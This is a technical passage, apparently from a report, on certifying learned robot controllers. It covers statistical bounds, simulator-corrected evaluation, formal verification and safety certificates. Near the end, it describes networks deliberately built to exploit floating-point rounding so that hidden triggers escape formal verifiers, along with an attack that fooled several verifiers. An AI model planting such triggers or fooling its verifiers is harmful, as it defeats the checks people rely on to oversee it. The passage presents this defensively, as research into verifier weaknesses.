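1. Before training, the maker fixes a probability distribution $P_0$ over policies, called the prior. For a neural network this might be the initial weights plus random noise.
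2. Training produces a second distribution, $P$, with different average weights and different amounts of noise.
3. The maker draws policies from $P$ and measures their average failure rate $\hat p$ in the $N$ training environments.
4. The maker computes the KL divergence of $P$ from $P_0$, the measure of distance that also limits the updates in Constrained Policy Optimization.

With confidence $1-\delta$, the failure rate in new environments from the same source is then at most

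$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For 1,000 training environments, a divergence of 10 and 99% confidence, the logarithm is 8.75 and the square root is $\sqrt{18.75/2000}\approx0.097$. The bound is thus about ten percentage points above the training failure rate. For 1,000 fresh test environments, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, gives a margin of

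$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2\times1000}}\approx0.048.$$

So fresh environments are about twice as useful here. Both formulas are crude when failures are rare, but sharper versions exist. With no failures, the sharper PAC-Bayes bound is 1.9%, and the exact count for a fresh test gives a bound of 0.46%.

This comparison favours fresh tests because it assumes that another 1,000 environments are available, as they are from a simulator that generates random layouts. Bounds from training are worth having when environments are harder to get. A maker with laser scans of 1,000 real warehouses, for example, has to hold some back for testing. With 800 scans for training and 200 for testing, the Hoeffding margin is 0.107, slightly worse than the PAC-Bayes margin from using all 1,000 scans for both purposes.

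A divergence of 10 is a tight limit for a neural network. If $P_0$ and $P$ add noise of the same standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, the divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts in the average weights, with each shift measured in units of $\sigma$. Irfan and colleagues' small driving policy has 73,986 weights, so a typical weight could shift by only 1.6% of $\sigma$. The policy would have to drive well while random noise moved each weight about sixty times as far as training did. Developers often avoid this by training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest, but that again requires holding data back.

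Most training records do not contain everything an inspector needs to check the bound: the averages and noise levels of both distributions, a complete list of the $N$ environments, and proof that the maker fixed the prior before training. A maker who chose the prior afterwards could centre it on the trained weights, which would make the divergence zero and the bound invalid. Depositing a hash of the prior before training would prove that it was not chosen afterwards.

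The basic theorem covers a robot that draws a new policy from $P$ for each use, much like the mixture policies in Lagrangian training. Paccagnan and colleagues use a version that covers a single draw, so a maker could draw one set of weights and install it on every robot. If the maker drew twenty sets and kept the best, it would have to correct for that choice, as it would when choosing among seeds.

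### PAC-Bayes on simulated and real robots

Majumdar and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to give such guarantees for learned policies on robots with continuous motion and rich sensors. Their first example was a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that drives at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders, guided by 20 distance readings. Training only involved weighing 50 ready-made steering rules against each other. With 100 training environments, the bound on the collision rate was 17.8%, and the measured rate in 100,000 new environments was about 8.7%. With 10,000 training environments, the bound fell to 9.6% and the measured rate was 8.3%.

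They also trained a simulated robot arm to grasp 2,000 objects from a public collection of 3D models. They kept an existing image-recognition network fixed and trained only the three layers after it, with a prior that favoured gripping an object near its centre. The bound on the failure rate was 29.4%, and the policy failed on 18.0% of 1,000 new objects.

The third test used a real drone, the Parrot Swing, in a netted area with cylindrical obstacles. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a bound of 11.4% on the failure rate, and the drone failed in 2 of 20 flights. The agreement is encouraging, but 20 flights are too few to confirm the bound, since alone they show only that the failure rate is below 28%, with 95% confidence. The theorem covers new simulated environments, not real flights, so the drone's success depended on an accurate model of how it flies. The drone had no obstacle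 sensor. A motion-tracking system located the drone and the obstacles, and a computer on the ground calculated what a sensor would have measured.

### Scenario and compression bounds

A second family of methods is based on how many of the training examples determined the result. Suppose the maker of the delivery robot sets only one number, the distance from an obstacle at which the robot starts to brake. The maker tries 1,000 floors, drawn at random from those the robot will meet, and picks the shortest distance that works on all of them. This distance depends only on the slipperiest floor, so removing the other 999 would not change it. The robot can fail only on a floor slipperier than that one. The chance that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all floors are slipperier is $(1-\varepsilon)^{1000}$, so with 95% confidence the share is below 0.3%. A test on 1,000 new floors with no failures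 would give the same bound, even though here the maker used every floor in the design.

The scenario approach extends this reasoning to larger design problems. An engineer optimises a design subject to a constraint from each sampled scenario, then counts the scenarios whose removal would change the design. The fewer there are, the lower the bound on the probability that the design violates the constraint from a new scenario.

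The theory needs a property called preference. If training on the full data gives a result that a small subset fixes, then dropping any of the other examples must not change which subset that is. Many ordinary training algorithms lack this property. Pick-to-Learn, the method of Paccagnan and colleagues, wraps a loop around any training algorithm to provide it:

1. Start with an initial policy and an empty training set.
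2. Test the current policy on every example outside the training set.
3. If it fails on any, move the worst failure into the training set and retrain on that set.
4. Repeat until the policy succeeds on all the remaining examples.
5. Count the $k$ examples in the training set.

With confidence $1-\delta$, the failure rate on new examples is then at most the $\varepsilon$ that solves

$$\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}=\frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{m=k}^{N-1}\binom{m}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}.$$

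The table compares the formula's results with those of a fresh test, both for 1,000 examples and 99% confidence.

| $k$ | Bound if training used $k$ of 1,000 examples | Bound after $k$ failures in 1,000 fresh trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65% | 0.46% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| 200 | 25% | 23% |

Each example that the policy had to learn from weakens the guarantee roughly as much as one failure in a fresh test would. Certifying a limit of one collision in 10,000 missions for a policy determined by ten examples would take about 250,000 examples in total.

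A better proof will not reduce these numbers. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, constructed cases for every number of examples and every confidence level in which the true rate exceeds the bound with a probability as close to $\delta$ as one likes. Their constructions use only random numbers between 0 and 1. A smaller bound therefore requires more data or a further assumption about the policy or the environment.

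For reinforcement learning, the main obstacle is the way makers normally train. The delivery robot's policy learns from every random layout it meets, so $k=N$ and the bound is 100%. A maker therefore cannot derive this certificate from the record of an ordinary run. The maker has to fix the list of layouts first and train only on those the loop selects, though each retraining may start from the previous policy. The record must contain the seed, the order in which the loop selected layouts, and the full list of layouts, including those never used for training. An inspector can check the result by retraining on the selected layouts and testing the policy on the rest. A missing layout should raise suspicion, since a maker could lower $k$ by deleting the difficult ones.

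Paccagnan and colleagues tested the method entirely in simulation. Their cleanest comparison uses a system with a single state variable and a controller with two adjustable numbers, where failure means exceeding a cost limit. They repeated it 10,000 times with 128 examples each. On average, Pick-to-Learn gave a smaller bound than PAC-Bayes and a slightly better controller. The table shows these averages next to the earlier results. All the bounds have 99% confidence.

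| Task | Method | Data | Bound on failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle among obstacles (Majumdar and colleagues) | PAC-Bayes | 100 environments | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Same vehicle | PAC-Bayes | 10,000 environments | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Grasping (Majumdar and colleagues) | PAC-Bayes | 2,000 objects | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| One-variable system (Paccagnan and colleagues) | PAC-Bayes | 128 examples | 35.3% | 17.9% |
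| Same system | Pick-to-Learn | 128 examples | 29.4% | 16.4% |

The bounds held and some were fairly close, but the failure rates they describe are between 8% and 18%, which is too high to certify a robot that works around people. In a more realistic task, a simulated drone had to reach a target in gusty wind without entering forbidden areas. Using 50 recorded wind patterns, Pick-to-Learn certified a success rate of 64% on average, compared with 38% for an established method that first builds a guaranteed model of the drone's motion.

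In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) apply the scenario approach to policies that have already had ordinary training. They run the trained policy 1,000 times, mark each run as safe or unsafe, and fit two boundaries around the safe states, one strict and one generous. From these they calculate lower and upper limits on the violation rate, with 99.9% confidence. They then continue training from starting points that lead into the zone between the two boundaries, where it is least clear whether the policy is safe.

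In simulation, further training with the special starting points lowered the upper limit from 41% to 18% for a four-legged robot and from 48% to 15% for a cart balancing a pole. The same amount of further training without those starting points left the limits at 45% and 43%. The boundaries are therefore useful for finding weak spots, but the figures are weak certificates, since even 15% is 1,500 times the delivery robot's limit.

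The limits may also be too low, because Prashant and Easwaran calculate them with a shortened version of the formula in their source theorem. When there are no violations and the boundary has one adjustable number, the shortened formula gives a limit of zero. The theorem gives 0.7%, the same as simply counting 1,000 runs without a violation. A certifier should ask for the limits to be recalculated from the theorem.

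### Many simulated missions and a few physical ones

All these bounds apply to the place the examples came from, which is usually a simulator. Physical trials apply to the real robot, but researchers typically run only 20 to 40 of them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two with a technique called prediction-powered inference. They run $n$ trials both physically and in simulation, with the same object in the same position, and $N$ further trials in simulation only. If $y$ is a physical score and $f$ a simulated one, the simplest version of the estimate is

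$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j).$$

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. If the delivery robot succeeds in 95% of 60 paired missions in simulation but only 85% in reality, the correction is 10 percentage points. If it also succeeds in 94% of 2,000 simulated missions, the estimate is 94 − 10 = 84%. An inaccurate simulator widens the interval around the estimate but doesn't invalidate the method.

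The simulations help only if they predict the results of individual trials. With many simulations, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences $y-f$ between physical and simulated scores, so the method helps if these differences vary less than the physical scores do. If the two kinds of score have equal variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5. A simulator with the right average success rate can be useless if it fails on different missions from the real robot.

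Badithela and colleagues tested this with a Franka Panda arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They gave partial credit, for example when the robot grasped an object but failed to release it in the right place.

- A policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate had to handle the other objects. The correlation was 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the 90% interval for the average score shrank from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Getting the same precision from physical trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort by their measure of savings.
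- For $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy that they adapted to the task, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%, with more than 2,100 further simulations.
- When they left out the hardest of the four starting positions for $\pi_0$, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer helped at all.

Further simulation soon added little. For $\pi_0$, the most efficient version of the method got nearly all the available benefit from the first 500 extra simulations, because the 60 paired trials limited how much simulation could help.

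The guarantee assumes that the paired objects and the simulation-only objects come from the same source. In these experiments, the 60 paired objects came from the laboratory's collection and the simulation-only objects came from public libraries of 3D models, after Badithela and colleagues had removed types with no physical counterpart. They acknowledge that a large set of real objects with matching models would be better but does not yet exist. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same correction for robot arms, addresses this problem by drawing all the environments from one distribution and then picking at random those that the robot will also face physically.

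The method measures average performance with fewer trials, but it helps very little with rare accidents. If the simulator cannot produce a failure, the paired trials reveal it only if it happens during one of them. If the delivery robot and its simulation agree in all 60 paired missions, the rule of three implies that they could still disagree in almost 5% of missions. Without some further assumption about the simulator, showing that unforeseen collisions happen less than once in 10,000 missions still takes about 30,000 physical missions.

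### When the robot's missions differ from the sample

Every bound so far assumes that the robot will meet missions drawn from the same distribution as the examples. This matters even for a policy with frozen weights. Pai defines the failure probability of such a component as

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)\,P(x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)$ is 1 if the component gives a wrong output for input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The frozen weights determine which inputs lead to failure, and the site determines how often those inputs occur. A failure rate therefore belongs to a policy and a place together.

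Suppose the delivery robot never collides on dry floors and collides in one mission in ten on wet ones. In the test warehouse, one mission in 2,000 crosses a wet floor, so the collision rate is 1 in 20,000, which is within the permitted limit of 1 in 10,000. A customer then uses the robot in a loading bay where one mission in 20 crosses a wet floor. The collision rate rises to 1 in 200, fifty times the limit, even though the policy's weights are unchanged and the test report is still correct about the warehouse.

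The missions also have to be independent. If 100 robots complete 30,000 missions in one warehouse during a dry month, the missions all take place under much the same conditions, so in the formula they may count as closer to a handful of trials than to 30,000.

Majumdar and colleagues offer a version of their bound for a limited change in conditions. It assumes that the KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the training distribution is at most some number $B$. If $p$ is the failure rate under training conditions, the rate in deployment is at most the largest $p'$ that satisfies

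$$p'\ln\frac{p'}{p}+(1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\le B.$$

They tested this with the simulated vehicle, using mostly small obstacles in training and a wider mix in deployment, which corresponds to $B\approx0.082$. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary bound under training conditions was 7.0%, and the measured rate was 5.4%. The bound that allows for the shift was 19.7%, and the measured rate after the shift was 8.2%. This second gap is wide because the bound must hold for the worst change of that size, in which the extra missions are exactly those where the policy fails.

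When failures are rare, the allowance is far larger than the failure rate itself. For a policy whose collision rate is known to be exactly one in 10,000 missions, the same $B$ of 0.082 gives a limit of 1.9%, or about one collision in 52 missions. A change as mild as a different mix of obstacle sizes could remove nearly all the assurance from 30,000 collision-free missions, and more tests under the original conditions would not restore it.

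Someone also has to choose $B$. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they had created both distributions, but the maker of a delivery robot doesn't know the distribution of missions at a future customer's site. If the site includes something that had no chance of appearing in training, the divergence is infinite and there is no bound. For example, this happens if a floor at the site has a friction coefficient of 0.3 and the simulator never went below 0.6.

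A simpler assumption is that no kind of mission is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most $c$ times the rate in the test. In the loading bay $c$ is 100, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 200. A maker can estimate $c$ for recorded conditions, such as wet floors or heavy loads, by comparing how often they occur in the test and during a few weeks at the new site, but can't do this for conditions that nobody thought to record.

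## Mathematical verification of the trained policy

A formal proof shows that a property holds for every input in a stated range, so unlike a failure rate, it does not depend on how often each situation occurs. A proof that covered the whole robot would be the strongest evidence available to a certifier.

### Proving a property for every input

Most verifiers are designed for networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. The verifier searches the given range of inputs for a counterexample, which is an input whose output violates the required property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the property holds throughout the range.

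Suppose a toy policy for the delivery robot reads the distance $x$ to a shelf, from 0 to 1 metre, and commands the speed

$$v(x)=\max(0,\,2x)-\max(0,\,2x-1).$$

The property to prove is that $v$ never exceeds 1 metre per second. The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network. The first unit outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $v$ lies between −1 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove the property, because it combines the first unit's output at 1 metre with the second unit's output at half a metre or less. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.5, where the second unit switches on. Below 0.5 that unit is off and $v=2x$, which is at most 1. Above 0.5 both units are on and $v=2x-(2x-1)=1$, so the property holds in both cases.

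If training had produced $\max(0,\,1.8x-0.9)$ for the second unit instead, the same search would find a counterexample at $x=1$, where the speed is 1.1.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could require $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Its solver reduces the work by splitting ReLUs into on and off cases as late as possible. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input sum and its output, and at first lets their values violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one by one with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. It splits a ReLU only occasionally, when repairs are not enough. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly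 used for camera images.

Many later verifiers compute cheap bounds first and split the problem only where the bounds are inconclusive, often on graphics processors.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research has used one example, an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation from a Markov decision process, instead of training the system by trial and error, and stored the advice in a large table. They then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

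Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. The networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

All these properties concern a single decision, but a collision results from a long series of decisions and the aircraft's response to each. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole series. They started from every possible collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other at the same height, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the aircraft could have reached it from more than 60,760 feet apart. To keep the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings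 to a grid before each run of a network.

The analysis made the problem as easy as possible for the collision-avoidance system by assuming perfect sensors, advice that takes effect at once, and another aircraft that flies straight. Refining the grid nevertheless revealed collisions that also occur in the original system, which doesn't use rounding. Under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed, the version with rounding could be proved safe. The finding concerns an early prototype, but it shows that a certifier cannot infer safe flight from a list of proved properties of the network.

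Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, take a different approach for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. They run the network at every point of the table and list each input where it gives the wrong advice. In operation, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the input is not on it. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and reproduced at least 97% of the table. With their lists, they took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for horizontal advice, and more than ten times less for vertical advice.

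The combined system is correct at every grid point by construction, but this proves nothing about the inputs between them. An earlier study of the same idea covered those inputs by using formal verifiers to check whole boxes of inputs. It needed 304,000 boxes even though it fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only aircraft at the same height. In both studies, "correct" means that the system agrees with the table, so the system would reproduce any mistake in the table. A reinforcement-learning developer usually has no such table, since the purpose of training is to find the right actions.

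### From the network to the moving robot

The toy policy's speed limit does not show that the robot will stop in time. That requires equations for how the robot moves. Suppose it drives straight at the shelf, updates its speed ten times a second and reaches each commanded speed at once. Its distance after one step is

$$x'=x-0.1\,v(x).$$

Within half a metre of the shelf this equals $0.8x$, so the robot keeps slowing down and never touches the shelf.

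Reachability analysis tries to prove this by computing a set that contains every position the robot could be in after each step. Suppose the robot starts between 0.2 and 0.5 metres away, so that its speed is between 0.4 and 1 metre per second. If the verifier uses ranges alone, it combines the shortest distance with the highest speed and calculates that the robot will be between 0.1 and 0.46 metres away after one step. The true range is 0.16 to 0.4 metres. The error grows with every step. The lower end falls to 0.008 metres after the second step and −0.08 after the third, so the verifier can no longer rule out a collision, even though none occurs. More precise sets delay this problem but take more computation.

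A certificate removes the need to follow the robot over many steps. It is a function $V$ of the robot's state that combines a barrier function, as used in safety filters, with a Lyapunov function, which measures progress towards a goal. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows state $s$ and action $a$, the certificate has to satisfy three conditions for some numbers $\alpha>\beta$ and $\varepsilon>0$:

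- $V(s)\le\beta$ in every state where the robot may start.
- $V(s)-V(f(s,\pi(s)))\ge\varepsilon$ in every state outside the goal with $V(s)\le\beta$.
- $V(s)\ge\alpha$ in every unsafe state.

The robot starts with a value of at most $\beta$, and the value falls with each step, so it never reaches a state with a value of $\alpha$ or more. Nor can the value fall for ever if it has a minimum, so the robot eventually reaches the goal. (Low values are safe here, whereas the barrier function $h$ of a safety filter is positive in safe states.)

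For the toy robot, let the goal be any distance up to 0.1 metres from the shelf, and let $V(x)=x$ for positive distances and $V(x)=2$ for a collision. If the robot starts at most 1 metre away, the conditions hold with $\beta=1$, $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$. They guarantee that the robot reaches the goal within 45 steps, although it actually takes at most 13.

For a real policy, $V$ is usually a second neural network, because nobody can guess a suitable formula. The solver still only has to check one step at a time. It searches for a state in which $V$, the policy and the equations of motion together violate one of the conditions.

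### A spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) verified a learned controller for a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another (*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*). The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities. The speed limit falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.22 metres per second at 10 metres to 0.2 at the docking point.

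They first trained policies of several sizes in the ordinary way and simulated 4,000 flights with each. Almost all the policies docked reliably, but their safety varied without any clear pattern. The policy with two layers of 32 units kept to the speed limit in only 5% of flights, the one with 64 units per layer in all of them, and the one with 200 units per layer in 92%. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, and checking 50 steps directly would have required giving the solver 50 linked copies of the network.

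For the proof they chose a policy with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30. Their procedure, which alternates between training and verification, has four steps:

1. Train an initial policy by reinforcement learning.
2. Train the policy and the certificate together until neither violates the conditions at any sampled state.
3. Let a solver search all states for a violation.
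4. If it finds one, add nearby states to the training data and return to step 2.

Each attempt had a limit of 12 hours. Ordinary certificates succeeded only once, for the smallest set of starting positions. Fixing the certificate's values in the goal and in the unsafe region by hand, as in the toy example, helped because the network then had to learn only the rest. This worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the centre in each direction, though only in two of five attempts at that distance. Training a chain of policies, each of which brings the spacecraft into the region where the next one has a proof, extended the range further. A chain of five policies reached 11 metres in a little over nine hours, counting the fastest run at each stage. The original benchmark starts up to 150 metres away.

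They proved that the modelled spacecraft eventually docks and never exceeds its speed limit on the way. The guarantee on docking time is weak, because the verified decrease in $V$ per step is only $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, so $V$ could take up to ten million steps to fall by one unit. The simulations suggest that docking takes far less time, but the certificate does not prove this.

The training had to change before any proof was possible. In a companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues first tried to verify the benchmark's original controller, which has two layers of 256 units. Verification was slow and produced counterexamples in many regions. In one counterexample, the spacecraft flew steadily away from its target before turning round. They then reduced the network to 20 units per layer, replaced its smooth units with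 ReLUs, removed two of its inputs, and changed the reward to favour direct approaches.

With the new controller, they proved that from any state within 25 metres in each direction, at speeds of up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis, either the distance or the speed decreases within 12 steps. This took 71 separate proofs. The median time was under two seconds, but the slowest proof took 72 minutes, and regions near the target were the hardest. This does not prove that the spacecraft will dock, which would also require showing that it keeps getting closer once it has begun to approach. Three kinds of reachability analysis failed on the same problem. One divided the states into cells and found paths from every cell out of the area under study, including some that the spacecraft could not follow.

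### Counterexamples as training material

*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, builds verification into training from the start. The method divides the possible states into boxes and gives the policy the edges of the current box instead of the exact state, so the policy takes the same action everywhere in the box. It then uses the equations of motion to compute which boxes the system could enter next, producing a finite map of boxes and transitions that a standard program called a model checker can search for violations. If the checker finds any, the method divides the boxes involved into smaller ones and continues training with the finer grid. The robot must use the same boxes in operation, because the proof depends on them.

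They tested six textbook control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with 16 combinations of network and property. Their method trained a policy and proved the property in all 16. For ordinarily trained policies, the verification tool Verisig 2.0 proved the property in only eight. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because Verisig 2.0 did not support the property in six of the other eight cases. Even so, three of the ordinarily trained policies violated the property in simulation, and none of the policies trained with the new method did.

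Since the policy is constant within each box, the size of the network hardly affects verification time. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, verification took 27 seconds for a network with two layers of 16 units and 29 seconds for one with two layers of 200. Verisig took 46 seconds and over an hour, respectively, for the corresponding ordinary policies.

The number of state variables matters much more. With ten intervals per variable, a system with four variables has 10,000 boxes. A full description of Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle includes the positions of the goal, the obstacle and eight unsafe zones, so it has at least 20 variables and $10^{20}$ boxes. Dividing only some of the variables finely would reduce the number of boxes, but there would still be too many to list.

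| Controller | State variables | Hidden layers of the policy | Verification time | What was proved about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft with certificates (Mandal and colleagues) | 4 | Five policies, each 2 × 20 | Just over 9 hours, including training | It docks and keeps to the speed limit, from up to 11 metres in each direction |
| Spacecraft, progress within 12 steps (Mandal and colleagues) | 4 | 2 × 20 | 0.02 seconds to 72 minutes for each of 71 regions | Distance or speed falls |
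| Six textbook problems (Jin and colleagues) | 2 to 4 | 2 × 16 to 3 × 200 | 1 second to 54 minutes per round | Safety limits, or arrival at a target |

These systems are much simpler than a humanoid or a robot that steers by camera. Some recent work on harder tasks uses "certificate" for something weaker. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) train a function on example runs to meet similar conditions, then count how often new runs violate them. Policies with fewer violations also solved more new tasks, so the count is a useful test score. But it covers only the states in those runs, so a certifier should not accept it as a proof about all states.

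### Why the training history no longer matters

The three conditions on a certificate depend on the policy, the equations of motion and the sets of starting, goal and unsafe states, but not on the reward function, the seed, the number of episodes or the training method. Anyone with the two networks and the equations can recheck the conditions. If they hold, the property holds in the model, even if the maker has lost or fabricated the entire training record.

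A proof does not need the statistical correction for choosing the best of twenty policies, because it cannot succeed by luck. Developers can also train on the counterexamples the solver finds without invalidating the evidence, because the solver searches all the states again after the retraining.

The training history still helps engineers decide what to test outside the stated property. The proof for the spacecraft, for example, does not cover how much fuel it uses or what it does if a thruster fails.

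### Certificates for motion that involves chance

The conditions above require $V$ to fall at every step, which is too strict if chance affects the motion. Suppose the delivery robot moves 10 centimetres towards its goal in nine steps out of ten and slips back 10 centimetres in the other. Its distance sometimes grows, but on average it shrinks by 8 centimetres per step. A supermartingale certificate $W$ requires only this kind of average progress:

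$$\mathbb{E}\left[W(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\right]\le W(s_t)-\varepsilon.$$

If $W$ is never negative and satisfies this condition everywhere outside the goal, the robot reaches the goal with probability 1. Certifiers usually need a numerical bound, such as a collision probability of at most $10^{-4}$. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) gives conditions on a function $V_0$ under which the probability of reaching a target is at least 1 minus the average of $V_0$ over the starting states. Proving a probability of at least 99.99% this way requires an average of at most $10^{-4}$.

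Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, connect such certificates to a quantity that reinforcement learning often computes anyway. The value $U(s)$ of a state is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step at its goal and 0 elsewhere, and stays at the goal once it arrives. From $n$ steps away, the value is then $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, which rises as the robot approaches. They prove that

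$$W(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-U(s)$$

is therefore a valid certificate, provided the robot is certain to reach the goal and the expected time it takes has an upper limit. Their theorems also cover more complicated requirements, such as visiting a place again and again while avoiding another.

An ordinary training record is still not a proof. It may contain a network that estimates the value, but usually for a different reward. The maker would have to evaluate the finished policy again with the special reward, and the result would have to be very accurate. With $\gamma=0.99$, the values go up to 100. If the expected number of remaining steps is 50, the robot's next step raises the value by at least 0.6 on average, but if it is 500, the average increase can be as small as 0.007. Errors in the estimated values larger than this increase could make a valid certificate fail the check.

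Abate and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by computing the values exactly for a slippery maze of 400 squares. For each of eight requirements, they tested one policy that was certain to meet it and one that was not. The check accepted all eight policies that were certain to meet their requirements and rejected the other eight, including one that met its requirement 83% of the time. They leave continuous motion, and therefore real robots, to future work.

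### Gaps between the proof and the robot

The proof for the toy robot assumes that the robot's distance readings are up to date. If each reading arrives 0.3 seconds late, a robot that starts 1 metre away drives through its goal zone and hits the shelf at 0.6 metres per second. The certificate is still valid for the model's equations, but they no longer describe the robot because they leave out the delay.

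Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, address this with a monitor that runs on the robot. After each action, it checks whether the observed change fits the equations in the proof. They prove that a learning controller stays safe as long as the monitor detects no mismatch and the controller chooses only actions already proved safe. After a mismatch, the controller may try any action, and the guarantee no longer holds. For the delivery robot on a wet floor, the monitor would detect that braking is weaker than the model predicts, but only after braking has begun. If the robot is already as close to an obstacle as would be safe on a dry floor, it can't stop in time.

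Verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but the robot's processor rounds every result. This rounding can make an ordinary network violate a property that was proved for it, as in Sena and colleagues' example. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a network deliberately built to exploit rounding can behave completely differently from the one that was verified.

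Researchers added a unit to an image classifier that computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$. At 64-bit precision the result is 1. 32-bit precision cannot represent $2^{24}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$, so the result is 0. Whether other units change the classifier's answers depends on this result. The altered network recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits at one precision and 0.11% at the other. The researchers ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on such networks, and all ten failed to detect the hidden behaviour. A second kind of trigger depends on the order in which the processor adds numbers. All ten configurations also missed the hardest version of this trigger, though that version did not activate on any of the eight platforms in the study.

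Szász and colleagues point out that running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it still verifies the ideal function and not the program on the device. They also dispute a published claim that one method gives valid results when the order of operations varies at random. They offer no finished solution, but they show that one standard method is reliable if the device always computes in the same order and the verifier matches the device's order, precision and rounding exactly. These conditions are easier to meet with a small policy on a simple onboard processor than with a large network on a graphics chip. Integer arithmetic with a known limit on rounding error is another option.

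These networks were designed to deceive, so the results do not show that ordinary policies often lose their proved properties. A large safety margin would absorb ordinary rounding errors, but proofs do not always leave one. The spacecraft certificate guarantees a decrease of $10^{-7}$ per step from values that can be close to 1, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $10^{-7}$ apart. Rounding in the policy's commands could use up that margin.

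**Errors in the verifier** are a separate risk, because a faulty tool can report a proof that doesn't exist. Some verifiers rely on general-purpose optimisation software, whose rounding errors can lead to wrong answers. Szász and colleagues repeated a 2021 attack that exploits these errors. It fooled three of the verifiers, all of which use such software, but none of those that rely on computed bounds alone. A certifier can reduce the risk by checking the result with a second tool of a different type, though two tools that both assume exact arithmetic would miss the same hidden trigger.

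The training record can help detect such triggers. In this study, Szász and colleagues inserted the extra units into a network that had already been trained. If a maker did the same, an inspector who repeated the training run would get a network without those units, and the mismatch would expose the change even though the verifiers had missed it.

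## Experiments on whether training evidence predicts later behaviour

A proof covers only the property it states, and few robots have a proof of anything as broad as "it will not hurt anyone". Instead, makers can usually show a rising reward curve, a high success rate in simulation and a clean training record. Suppose two controllers for the delivery robot look equally good on all three. Experiments by several groups bear on whether such controllers then behave alike, and often they do not. Most of these experiments use toy problems or a handful of policies, so they give better evidence that such differences exist than of how large they are.

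### Eight policies from one procedure

Liu trained eight policies with different seeds on each of two textbook problems. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and the score is the number of time steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. In Acrobot, a hinged double pendulum must swing its tip up to a given height. Each step loses a point, so a score of −500 means the tip never reached that height. The state is four numbers in CartPole and six in Acrobot, compared with the delivery vehicle's 48 readings. Each network has two layers of 64 units.

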